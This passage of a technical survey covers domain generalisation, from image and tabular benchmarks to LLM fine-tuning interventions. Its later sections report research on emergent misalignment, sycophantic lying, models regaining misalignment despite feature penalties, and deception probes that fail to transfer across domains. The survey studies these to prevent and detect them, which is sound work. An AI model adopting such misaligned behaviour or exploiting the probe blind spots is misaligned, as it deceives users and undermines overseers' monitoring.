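They discarded the images with the lowest scores, because many of those had wrong labels, and used the score to split the rest of the five datasets into a well-aligned part and a poorly aligned part. On the well-aligned part, recent methods sometimes beat a network trained on the target domain itself. On the poorly aligned part, every method did badly, and the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones.

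Teterwak and colleagues set the threshold at the score where accuracy starts to rise, which partly explains the low accuracy below it. Some of the images below it may also be hard for any classifier. The comparison between old and new methods doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that progress on the benchmark has mostly been on images that CLIP already handled well.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that weights pretrained with labels leak information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet. Training from scratch would avoid this, but PACS and VLCS are too small for it to work well. One compromise is to report both, as *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (Rai and Kurmi, 2026) does. It tests a penalty on unstable attention patterns with a ResNet-18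 trained from scratch, to isolate the penalty's effect, and with a pretrained ResNet-50, to allow comparison with other work. Most of the tables discussed so far include only results from pretrained networks.

### Causal features against all features

Nobody can list the stable features of an image dataset in advance, but each column in a table of survey answers or medical records has a meaning. A researcher can therefore choose the columns that cause the outcome and test whether a predictor limited to them generalises better to new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

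For each task, they used existing research to define a strict set of causal features and a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. For predicting diabetes, for example, the strict set includes education and former smoking. The wider set adds obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is in neither set, because diabetes contributes to it.

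In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, both in the training domains and in new ones. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in a new domain than the causal predictors' accuracy did. The causal predictor had the smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, and it did so by predicting the most common outcome. Five tasks had features that the outcome causes. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains every time, although predictors that used only these features sometimes did extremely badly there. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test invariant risk minimisation and similar methods, and none of these methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.

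The strict sets were often too small to be a fair test of invariance. In two hospital tasks they contained only 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal predictor did little more than predict the most common outcome. The wider sets are a better comparison, but models trained on them were also less accurate than models trained on all features. In 15 tasks, using the wider sets instead of all features made no measurable difference to how much accuracy dropped in a new domain.

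Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. In one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, a few subsets beat the full set. All of these subsets left out the skill being tested, which is surely a cause of a right answer. So removing a feature can help in practice, but here the harmful feature was causal.

Their explanation is that the domains may be reweightings of one another, in which case the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the domains differ only in how often each combination of feature values occurs, but not if the weights also depend on the label. In the two-feature example, every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, because Gaussian densities never reach zero, yet the best classifier changes with a. The explanation therefore amounts to the claim that p(y|x), given all the features, is nearly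 the same across domains in these datasets, which would leave no shortcut to remove.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer a different explanation, in which the causal features themselves are unstable. Suppose a hidden variable u affects both a feature x and the outcome y:

x = u + noise and y = x + u + noise,

where the noise terms and u all have variance 1 within a domain. The mean m of u is 0 in one domain and 2 in another. The best prediction of y from x is 1.5x + m/2, so it shifts by 1 between the domains even though x is a cause of y. Now add a feature w = u + noise, with noise variance ¼, which has no effect on y. The best prediction becomes x + (m + x + 4w)/6, which shifts by only ⅓. The non-causal feature makes the relationship more stable because it reveals most of the hidden variable.

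In this situation, "causal" and "invariant" come apart, and deleting w would be a mistake by the standard of p(y|z). Reddy and colleagues argue that such confounding is common in tabular benchmarks, and that a model should then learn relationships specific to each domain as well as the invariant ones. Their results also put the advantage of using every feature in proportion. These are the accuracies in new domains:

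| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Reddy and colleagues found that the strict causal set performed worst for all five methods, but using all features worked best for only two. A careful selection that isn't too strict can evidently match the full set. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) also reports that its model did better with all variables than with only the causal ones.

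### Can the benchmarks show a benefit?

Restricting the features can improve performance on a test domain only if using the shortcut hurts performance there. The two-feature example shows what happens when it doesn't. Each row of this table is a classifier with score z₁ + r·z₂, so a larger r means more reliance on the spurious feature.

| Weight r on the spurious feature | Training domains (average) | New domain, a = 1.5 | New domain, a = −1 |
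|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 71.1% |
| 0.8 | 94.9% | 95.7% | 56.2% |
| 1.2 | 95.3% | 96.3% | 44.9% |

With a = 1.5, accuracy in the new domain rises with accuracy in training. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*, because plotting the two accuracies for many models gives roughly a rising line. On a benchmark built from that domain, the classifier that ignores the shortcut would rank last. With a = −1, the ranking reverses.

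Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks are of the first kind. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Roughly, the shortcut's relationship to the label must change enough that a model using the shortcut does worse in the test domain than one using only stable features. For the ERM classifier in the two-feature example, this happens when *a* is below about 0.47, the break-even point from the previous section.

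Most of the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still show accuracy on the line. They refer to "the few" well-specified datasets and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more. The image datasets in the audit came from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used suite, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The same account illustrates the problem with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs, which learned to look for the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model would score well at a test hospital where most collapsed lungs have already been treated, but it would fail patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

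Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already observed that, outside ColoredMNIST, the domain probably carries no information about how images map to labels. *OoD-Bench* (2022) separated benchmarks with unfamiliar-looking inputs from those where correlations change, and found that algorithms that did well on one kind had limitations on the other. An average over both kinds can hide a real benefit, as it nearly did for invariant risk minimisation on DomainBed.

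Averaging within a test set can hide it too. If 5% of the test images in the example came from the domain with a = −1 and the rest from a = 1.5, overall accuracy would rise from 84% to 94% as r increased from 0 to 1.2, while accuracy on that 5% fell from 84% to 45%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images like that 5%, in which higher in-domain accuracy goes with lower out-of-domain accuracy. In some benchmarks, they found such groups containing more than half of the test set.

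A search of this kind needs care, because mislabelled images produce the same pattern. A better classifier contradicts a wrong label more often. Teterwak and colleagues discarded 12% of VLCS because low alignment scores so often meant wrong labels. The groups Salaudeen and colleagues found were semantically coherent, which matters because groups produced by random labelling errors would not be.

A reversed test domain measures different things depending on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods did badly on ColoredMNIST when only the test domain reversed the link between colour and label. Adding a training domain with a weaker version of the usual link left a large gap in performance between the worst domain and the typical one. The gap was much smaller when the added training domain reversed the link instead. To test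 for shortcuts, a benchmark needs both a harmful shift and training domains that give a method some chance of detecting them.

The ERM results still hold. If a developer expects shifts like those in PACS or the tabular tasks, the benchmarks are informative and ordinary training is a sensible choice. Nastl and Hardt put the burden on advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed, which seems reasonable. But developers can't infer from a benchmark with accuracy on the line that the winning model doesn't use a shortcut.

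### Refitting only the last layer

Retraining only a network's last layer is a simpler alternative to invariance methods. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained networks with ERM on data containing a shortcut, then froze every layer except the last. They refitted that layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and nuisance attribute was equally common.

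Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds, from 47% to 88% on CelebA and from 66% to 75% on MultiNLI. These results are close to those of GroupDRO, which needs attribute labels for the whole training set. The ERM networks had evidently learned the features they needed, but their final layers had weighted those features badly.

The earlier example with a nuisance attribute c shows why this works. ERM puts weight on z₂, the feature that reflects c, because c agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. In balanced data c is unrelated to the label, so least squares gives z₂ no weight and accuracy is 84% in both groups. A correct projection would produce the same classifier, but training on balanced data doesn't require identifying the direction to remove. In a finite sample the weight on z₂ is not exactly zero. Its standard error is 0.5/√n for n balanced examples, so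 with 100 examples the weight on z₂ would typically be about a tenth of the weight on z₁.

Later work has mostly supported the claim about features. For *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layers of networks trained in several ways. ERM's features were highly competitive with those from methods designed to suppress shortcuts, and architecture and pretraining had a large effect on feature quality. *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found that refitting can help a great deal even when the worst group makes up only a small share of the held-out data. For domain generalisation, *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) argued that ERM may already learn sufficient features, and that a little target-domain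 data would be enough to refit the last layer well.

Yang and colleagues published a comparison of 19 methods' worst-group results in 2023. Last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. One possible reason is that NICO++ has many classes and contexts, so a balanced subset contains few examples of each.

### Projecting after training or constraining during it

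If ERM's features are usually good enough, there is a stronger case for projecting them after training, as ISR and GRIT both do. The features are then fixed, so the directions to remove can't drift as they can during training. A developer can also compare several subspaces by refitting only one layer.

If balanced data are available, a projection is probably unnecessary. Refitting on them can even make use of a spurious direction. For example, one feature might be z₁ + z₂ and the other z₂, where z₂ again reflects only the nuisance. A layer refitted on balanced data learns to subtract the second feature from the first, whereas deleting the second would leave the nuisance in the first. But balancing requires knowing the nuisance and having examples of every combination of label and nuisance. Without such a dataset, differences between domains or matched pairs can still reveal directions to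 remove.

Neither approach can recover a feature that the network never learned. If the last hidden layer of a network for the original two-feature example contains only the combination z₁ + 1.2z₂, a new linear layer can only rescale or reverse it, so accuracy in the domain with a = −1 cannot exceed 55%. A constraint during training could in principle prevent the network from merging the two features. Merging is a concern when the shortcut is very strong, as in the networks of Park and colleagues, whose compressed features kept colour and blurred the digit. However, the poor results on badly aligned images suggest that current fine-tuning methods don't reliably supply missing features either.

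A developer can find out which case applies by refitting the last layer on a small labelled sample in which the shortcut fails. If accuracy is high, the stable features are present and a projection can keep them. If accuracy stays low even with enough examples to fit the layer properly, no linear change to the head will help, and the developer needs different training data, a different objective or a better pretrained network.

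## Does it work in large language models?

A developer can often correct an image classifier's reliance on a shortcut by refitting one linear layer. A large language model has no single layer that determines whether its answers are honest or harmful, so researchers look for the relevant directions among its internal activations. A domain can be a topic, a prompt format or the data from one round of fine-tuning, and the unseen domain can be anything else users ask about.

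*Emergent misalignment* is a well-known failure of this kind. Models fine-tuned only to write code with security holes can give harmful answers to general questions, such as recommending self-harm. The training data fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (be harmful). Because all the data come from one domain, comparing domains cannot separate the two lessons.

### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

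Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, replace the missing comparison with human judgement about what each direction means. Their method, CAFT, has four steps:

1. *Find candidate directions.* One way is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract its original activations from its new ones, and compute the principal components of the differences. The other is to use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.
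2. *Interpret them.* A researcher reads the passages with the most extreme values along each candidate and marks the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
3. *Fine-tune the original model with those directions projected out.* The projection removes them from the activations and also from the gradients that flow back through the network.
4. *Remove the projection* and use the model normally.

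The first two steps use only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, so they need no data from the domain where the model might misbehave.

CAFT removes its projection after fine-tuning, whereas the projections in earlier sections stay in place at test time. Until then, the layers that receive the projected activations get no training signal about how to respond to the removed directions, so fine-tuning has little opportunity to strengthen the unwanted concept there. Whatever the original model did with that concept returns when the projection is removed. CAFT therefore suits preventing emergent misalignment, where the original model behaved well, but it seems a poor way to remove a fault that the model already had.

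Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, on insecure code. Some of the directions they marked were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. CAFT with principal components reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen and 6-fold in Mistral, and both models could still write insecure code. Sparse autoencoders helped less. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives a tenfold reduction, with no loss of performance on the training distribution.

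A projection could achieve this by making the model learn less of everything. To test that explanation, Casademunt and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models when both wrote insecure code at the same rate. Removing directions a researcher had chosen by meaning also worked better than removing random directions or just the top-ranked ones.

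### Shortcuts that hold in all the training data

Two further tasks had a shortcut that worked in every training example and failed in every test example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in training the correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype of the profession in the sentence. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them.

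Ordinary fine-tuning generalised wrongly on the pronoun task and on most versions of the double-question task. CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components on these tasks. The researchers could not have learned from the training data which feature would fail, so they supplied that information themselves by deciding that gender, or one of the topics, was irrelevant.

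CAFT did not always work. The team's earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), used sparse autoencoders to eliminate the gender shortcut completely, but succeeded in only 10 of 16 double-question scenarios. CAFT also failed in the later work on a scenario that paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. Casademunt and colleagues had trouble finding features that belonged to only one of these grammatical concepts. If a shortcut and a task share most of their directions, a projection can't cleanly separate them.

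The interpretation step also takes a lot of manual work, and automating it was less effective. For emergent misalignment, Casademunt and colleagues think training on demonstrations of good behaviour would probably work better when such data are available.

### When training finds another route

A projection blocks only the directions it includes, so the model may learn the unwanted behaviour through other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) observed this in *BLOCK-EM* with a related method that penalises directions instead of removing them.

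They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice and selected 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of 32. Each had to pass a causal test: pushing the feature one way had to make the original model misaligned, and pushing it the other way had to improve the misaligned model. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the added penalty

λ E[Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)²],

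where z_k is the current value of feature k and z_k⁰ is its value in a frozen copy of the original model. K⁺ contains the features that rise with misalignment and K⁻ those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the model can keep using these features as much as it did before.

After one pass through the data with ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but at the higher weight 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence.

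The 20 features found with financial advice also transferred when Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused them in fine-tuning on other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93% and success at the in-domain task fell by about 4%. This is a demanding test of in-domain performance, because the task was usually to give bad advice.

With further passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes in those layers can't have been the only way around the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated word, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal therefore still passed through layer 20, apparently along directions that the chosen features did not cover. A new search found more features to penalise, and penalising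 both sets kept misalignment lower.

As with GRIT, the danger is removing too few directions. CAFT also uses a fixed set of directions, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test it. Casademunt and colleagues warn that the subspace it removes may be "leaky".

### Why adding the direction can also help

*Persona Vectors* (2025) proposed preventative steering, which looks like the opposite of CAFT. The method takes the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it shows the opposite. It adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This also makes the model less likely to acquire the trait.

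A small model shows how both can work. Let h be the activation along the trait direction and s the activation along another direction that also helps to fit the data. Suppose the loss is (h + s − 1)²/2, and gradient descent changes h and s at the same rate. Projecting out the trait direction replaces h with 0 in the loss, and adding a vector of size ε replaces h with h + ε. The table gives the values after training, with the intervention removed. In the last column, h starts at 1 and s at 0.

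| Intervention during training | h, from 0 | s, from 0 | h, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Project out the trait direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Add 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Add 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the projection, changing h no longer reduces the loss, so training has to fit the data through s. The added vector instead supplies some of the trait, so training has less to learn through either h or s. If the vector is larger than needed to fit the data, training pushes h below its starting value. The model therefore predicts that addition can weaken a trait the network already has, which projection can't do, but that it can also interfere with other learning.

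*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model on "evil" answers and had another model rate how evil its behaviour was from 0 to 100. It scored about 92 without the evil vector, 33 when the vector was added during training at strength 2, and 3 at strength 9. In a model that was already evil, further training with the vector at strength 2 led to a score 61 points lower than further training without it. But when the training answers were also written in capital letters, strengths of 3 and above blocked that harmless habit too.

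They also measured the gradient directly. It pushed activations towards the evil direction at the start of ordinary training (average cosine 0.012), but away from it when the vector was added (cosine −0.021). The loss was lowest at strength 0.75, close to where the push changed sign. In the small model, the lowest loss and the sign change both occur at ε = 1.

In the small model, deleting the gradient along the trait direction would keep h at 0. But when Grant and colleagues deleted this component at every layer of the real model, the evil score barely changed, from 90.0 to 89.6. Forcing the component to point away from the trait reduced the score to 0.5. The model could evidently acquire the trait without any direct training signal along that direction, which suggests that blocking the gradient along a single direction is not enough. This does not show that CAFT would fail, because CAFT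 removes several directions, and removes them from the activations as well as the gradients.

### Comparing the two interventions

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared projection and addition on nine tasks, using models from several families. Each training set taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned.

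On average, adding a direction did better than CAFT on the two goals combined, but the confidence intervals were wide and the comparison favoured addition in two ways. On the four tasks involving emergent misalignment, Riché and colleagues compared the best of three added vectors with a single version of CAFT. They also had a language model choose CAFT's directions, which Casademunt and colleagues had found less effective than human interpretation. Their version of CAFT took its candidate directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, whereas the original used the task's own training data.

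Their own method did better than both on average. It first trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. It then attaches the adapter to the model, keeps the adapter's weights fixed during fine-tuning, and removes it afterwards. The principle is the same as adding a vector, but an adapter can express traits that a single direction might not capture.

Adding a vector during training also has drawbacks. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it more likely to invent things. Adding a hallucination vector during this training kept invention at its original level but reduced accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 79%. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 37%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did not fall when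 the vector was added during training, so that test alone would not have revealed the loss.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found larger side effects on whether models refuse harmful requests. They trained models on answers full of hallucinations and added a hallucination vector. At the highest strength, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still hallucinated in 77% of cases, but the share of one benchmark's harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72% to 4%. The hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, and the vector may have undone that damage. With sycophancy data and a sycophancy vector, the same measure rose from 8% to 12% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU scores changed by at most about two points as the strength varied.

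Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the small sycophancy effect may be noise. The large effect shows that a direction found by contrasting one trait can strongly affect another. A developer who projects out such a direction should expect it to affect other traits too, and should test more than the target trait and general knowledge.

### Reading truth across domains

Developers can also use a direction to monitor a model without changing it. If the same direction separated true from false statements everywhere, a linear probe could detect falsehoods on topics and in situations its developers had never tested.

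Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They treated five kinds of truth as domains: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They added two kinds of lying:

- *Sycophantic lying*, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- *Expectation-inverted lying*, where the prompt asks the model to act as a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the request and counts as a lie.

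Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain (guessing gives 0.5). Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising because its labels reverse literal truth.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. This shows that one direction can work across all the domains, but not that anyone could find it without labelled examples of each kind of lie. Yoo and Skapars' search for transferable components of a deception probe had the same limitation.

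To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weight vectors of two probes using

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test domain. Across pairs of domains, this explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe is nearly perfect there because it was trained on that domain, so its scores stand in for the labels. A close match with AUROC is therefore to be expected. The measure explains why weight vectors that look unrelated can make similar predictions, but it can't forecast performance in a domain without labels.

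### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues next looked for directions of different generality with a two-stage version of iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, project out its direction, and repeat. This gives a set of perpendicular *domain-general* directions.
2. With those directions removed, run the same procedure separately in each domain to find *domain-specific* directions.

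Before the second stage, they also removed directions shared by only some of the domains, to make the domain-specific directions more specific. The first general direction correctly classified 85% to 100% of examples in every domain. The domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domains and close to chance in most others.

A second experiment used LEACE to erase one kind of truth from the activations, and then trained new probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds remained perfect in their own domains. The information about those other kinds must therefore lie at least partly outside what LEACE removed. Some of the new probes still transferred between certain domains but failed on others, which suggests that some directions encode truth across several domains but not all.

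A direction can classify accurately even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses truth directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it compared correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by 0.05 on average, and the domain-general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second, so both effects were small.

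The test also favoured specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and the questions were factual. The sycophancy-specific direction did more harm than the general one. So the experiment doesn't establish that specific directions are generally better for steering. It shows that a direction can be good for monitoring and unhelpful for intervention.

### A truth probe that inverts

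The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both forms.

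A direction that represents whether the city and country belong together would behave like this. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The early direction would then represent y·p, which equals y in affirmative statements and −y in negated ones. This is the same reversal as in the two-feature example when a changes from 1 to −1, and it can't be detected from accuracy on affirmative statements.

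Poulis and colleagues' measurements support this account. At layer 7, an unstable direction, which reverses when a statement is negated, explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and a stable direction, which does not reverse, explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction dominated. Training on both affirmative and negated statements would expose the unstable direction, but it can't supply a stable one in layers where the model hasn't yet computed it.

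Even in late layers, the probes failed on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained to check whether exactly two of two listed cities were in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so part of the failure came from using the wrong direction. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of only presenting the statement, also changed the probes' directions and reduced transfer between the two prompt formats for several tasks.

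### Is there one invariant subspace?

A probe trained on all domains can succeed even if the domains share no representation, so its success is limited evidence that they share one. If the model represents factual truth along z₁ and sycophancy along z₂, and z₁ is zero in the sycophancy domain and z₂ is zero in the factual domain, then a probe that uses z₁ + z₂ works in both. The same probe is useless in a third domain that uses z₃. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this kind, which would explain why adding one did not improve the model's answers.

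Transfer from a single domain is better evidence, because the probe could not have learned directions from the other domains. By that test, the five kinds of truth share a subspace in the middle of the network, but it doesn't extend reliably to sycophancy. Training can also change how much the domains share. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards.

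Probes for other properties can also fail in new domains. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe to tell whether a moral question was framed in terms of rules or outcomes. It was 100% accurate on questions built from the same templates. When each of four data sources was held out in turn, it scored at least 90% on three and 52% on the fourth, where both framings began with almost the same words. It got 19 of 32 newly worded questions right, which guessing would match or beat about a fifth of the time, while a simple keyword search got 24. Adding the probe's direction to the activations still changed the model's moral judgements substantially, so a causal effect doesn't guarantee that a direction represents the same thing in a new domain.

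These studies therefore provide evidence for subspaces that are invariant over a particular set of topics, prompts and layers. None identifies a subspace for truth or moral framing that a developer could safely assume is invariant outside that set.
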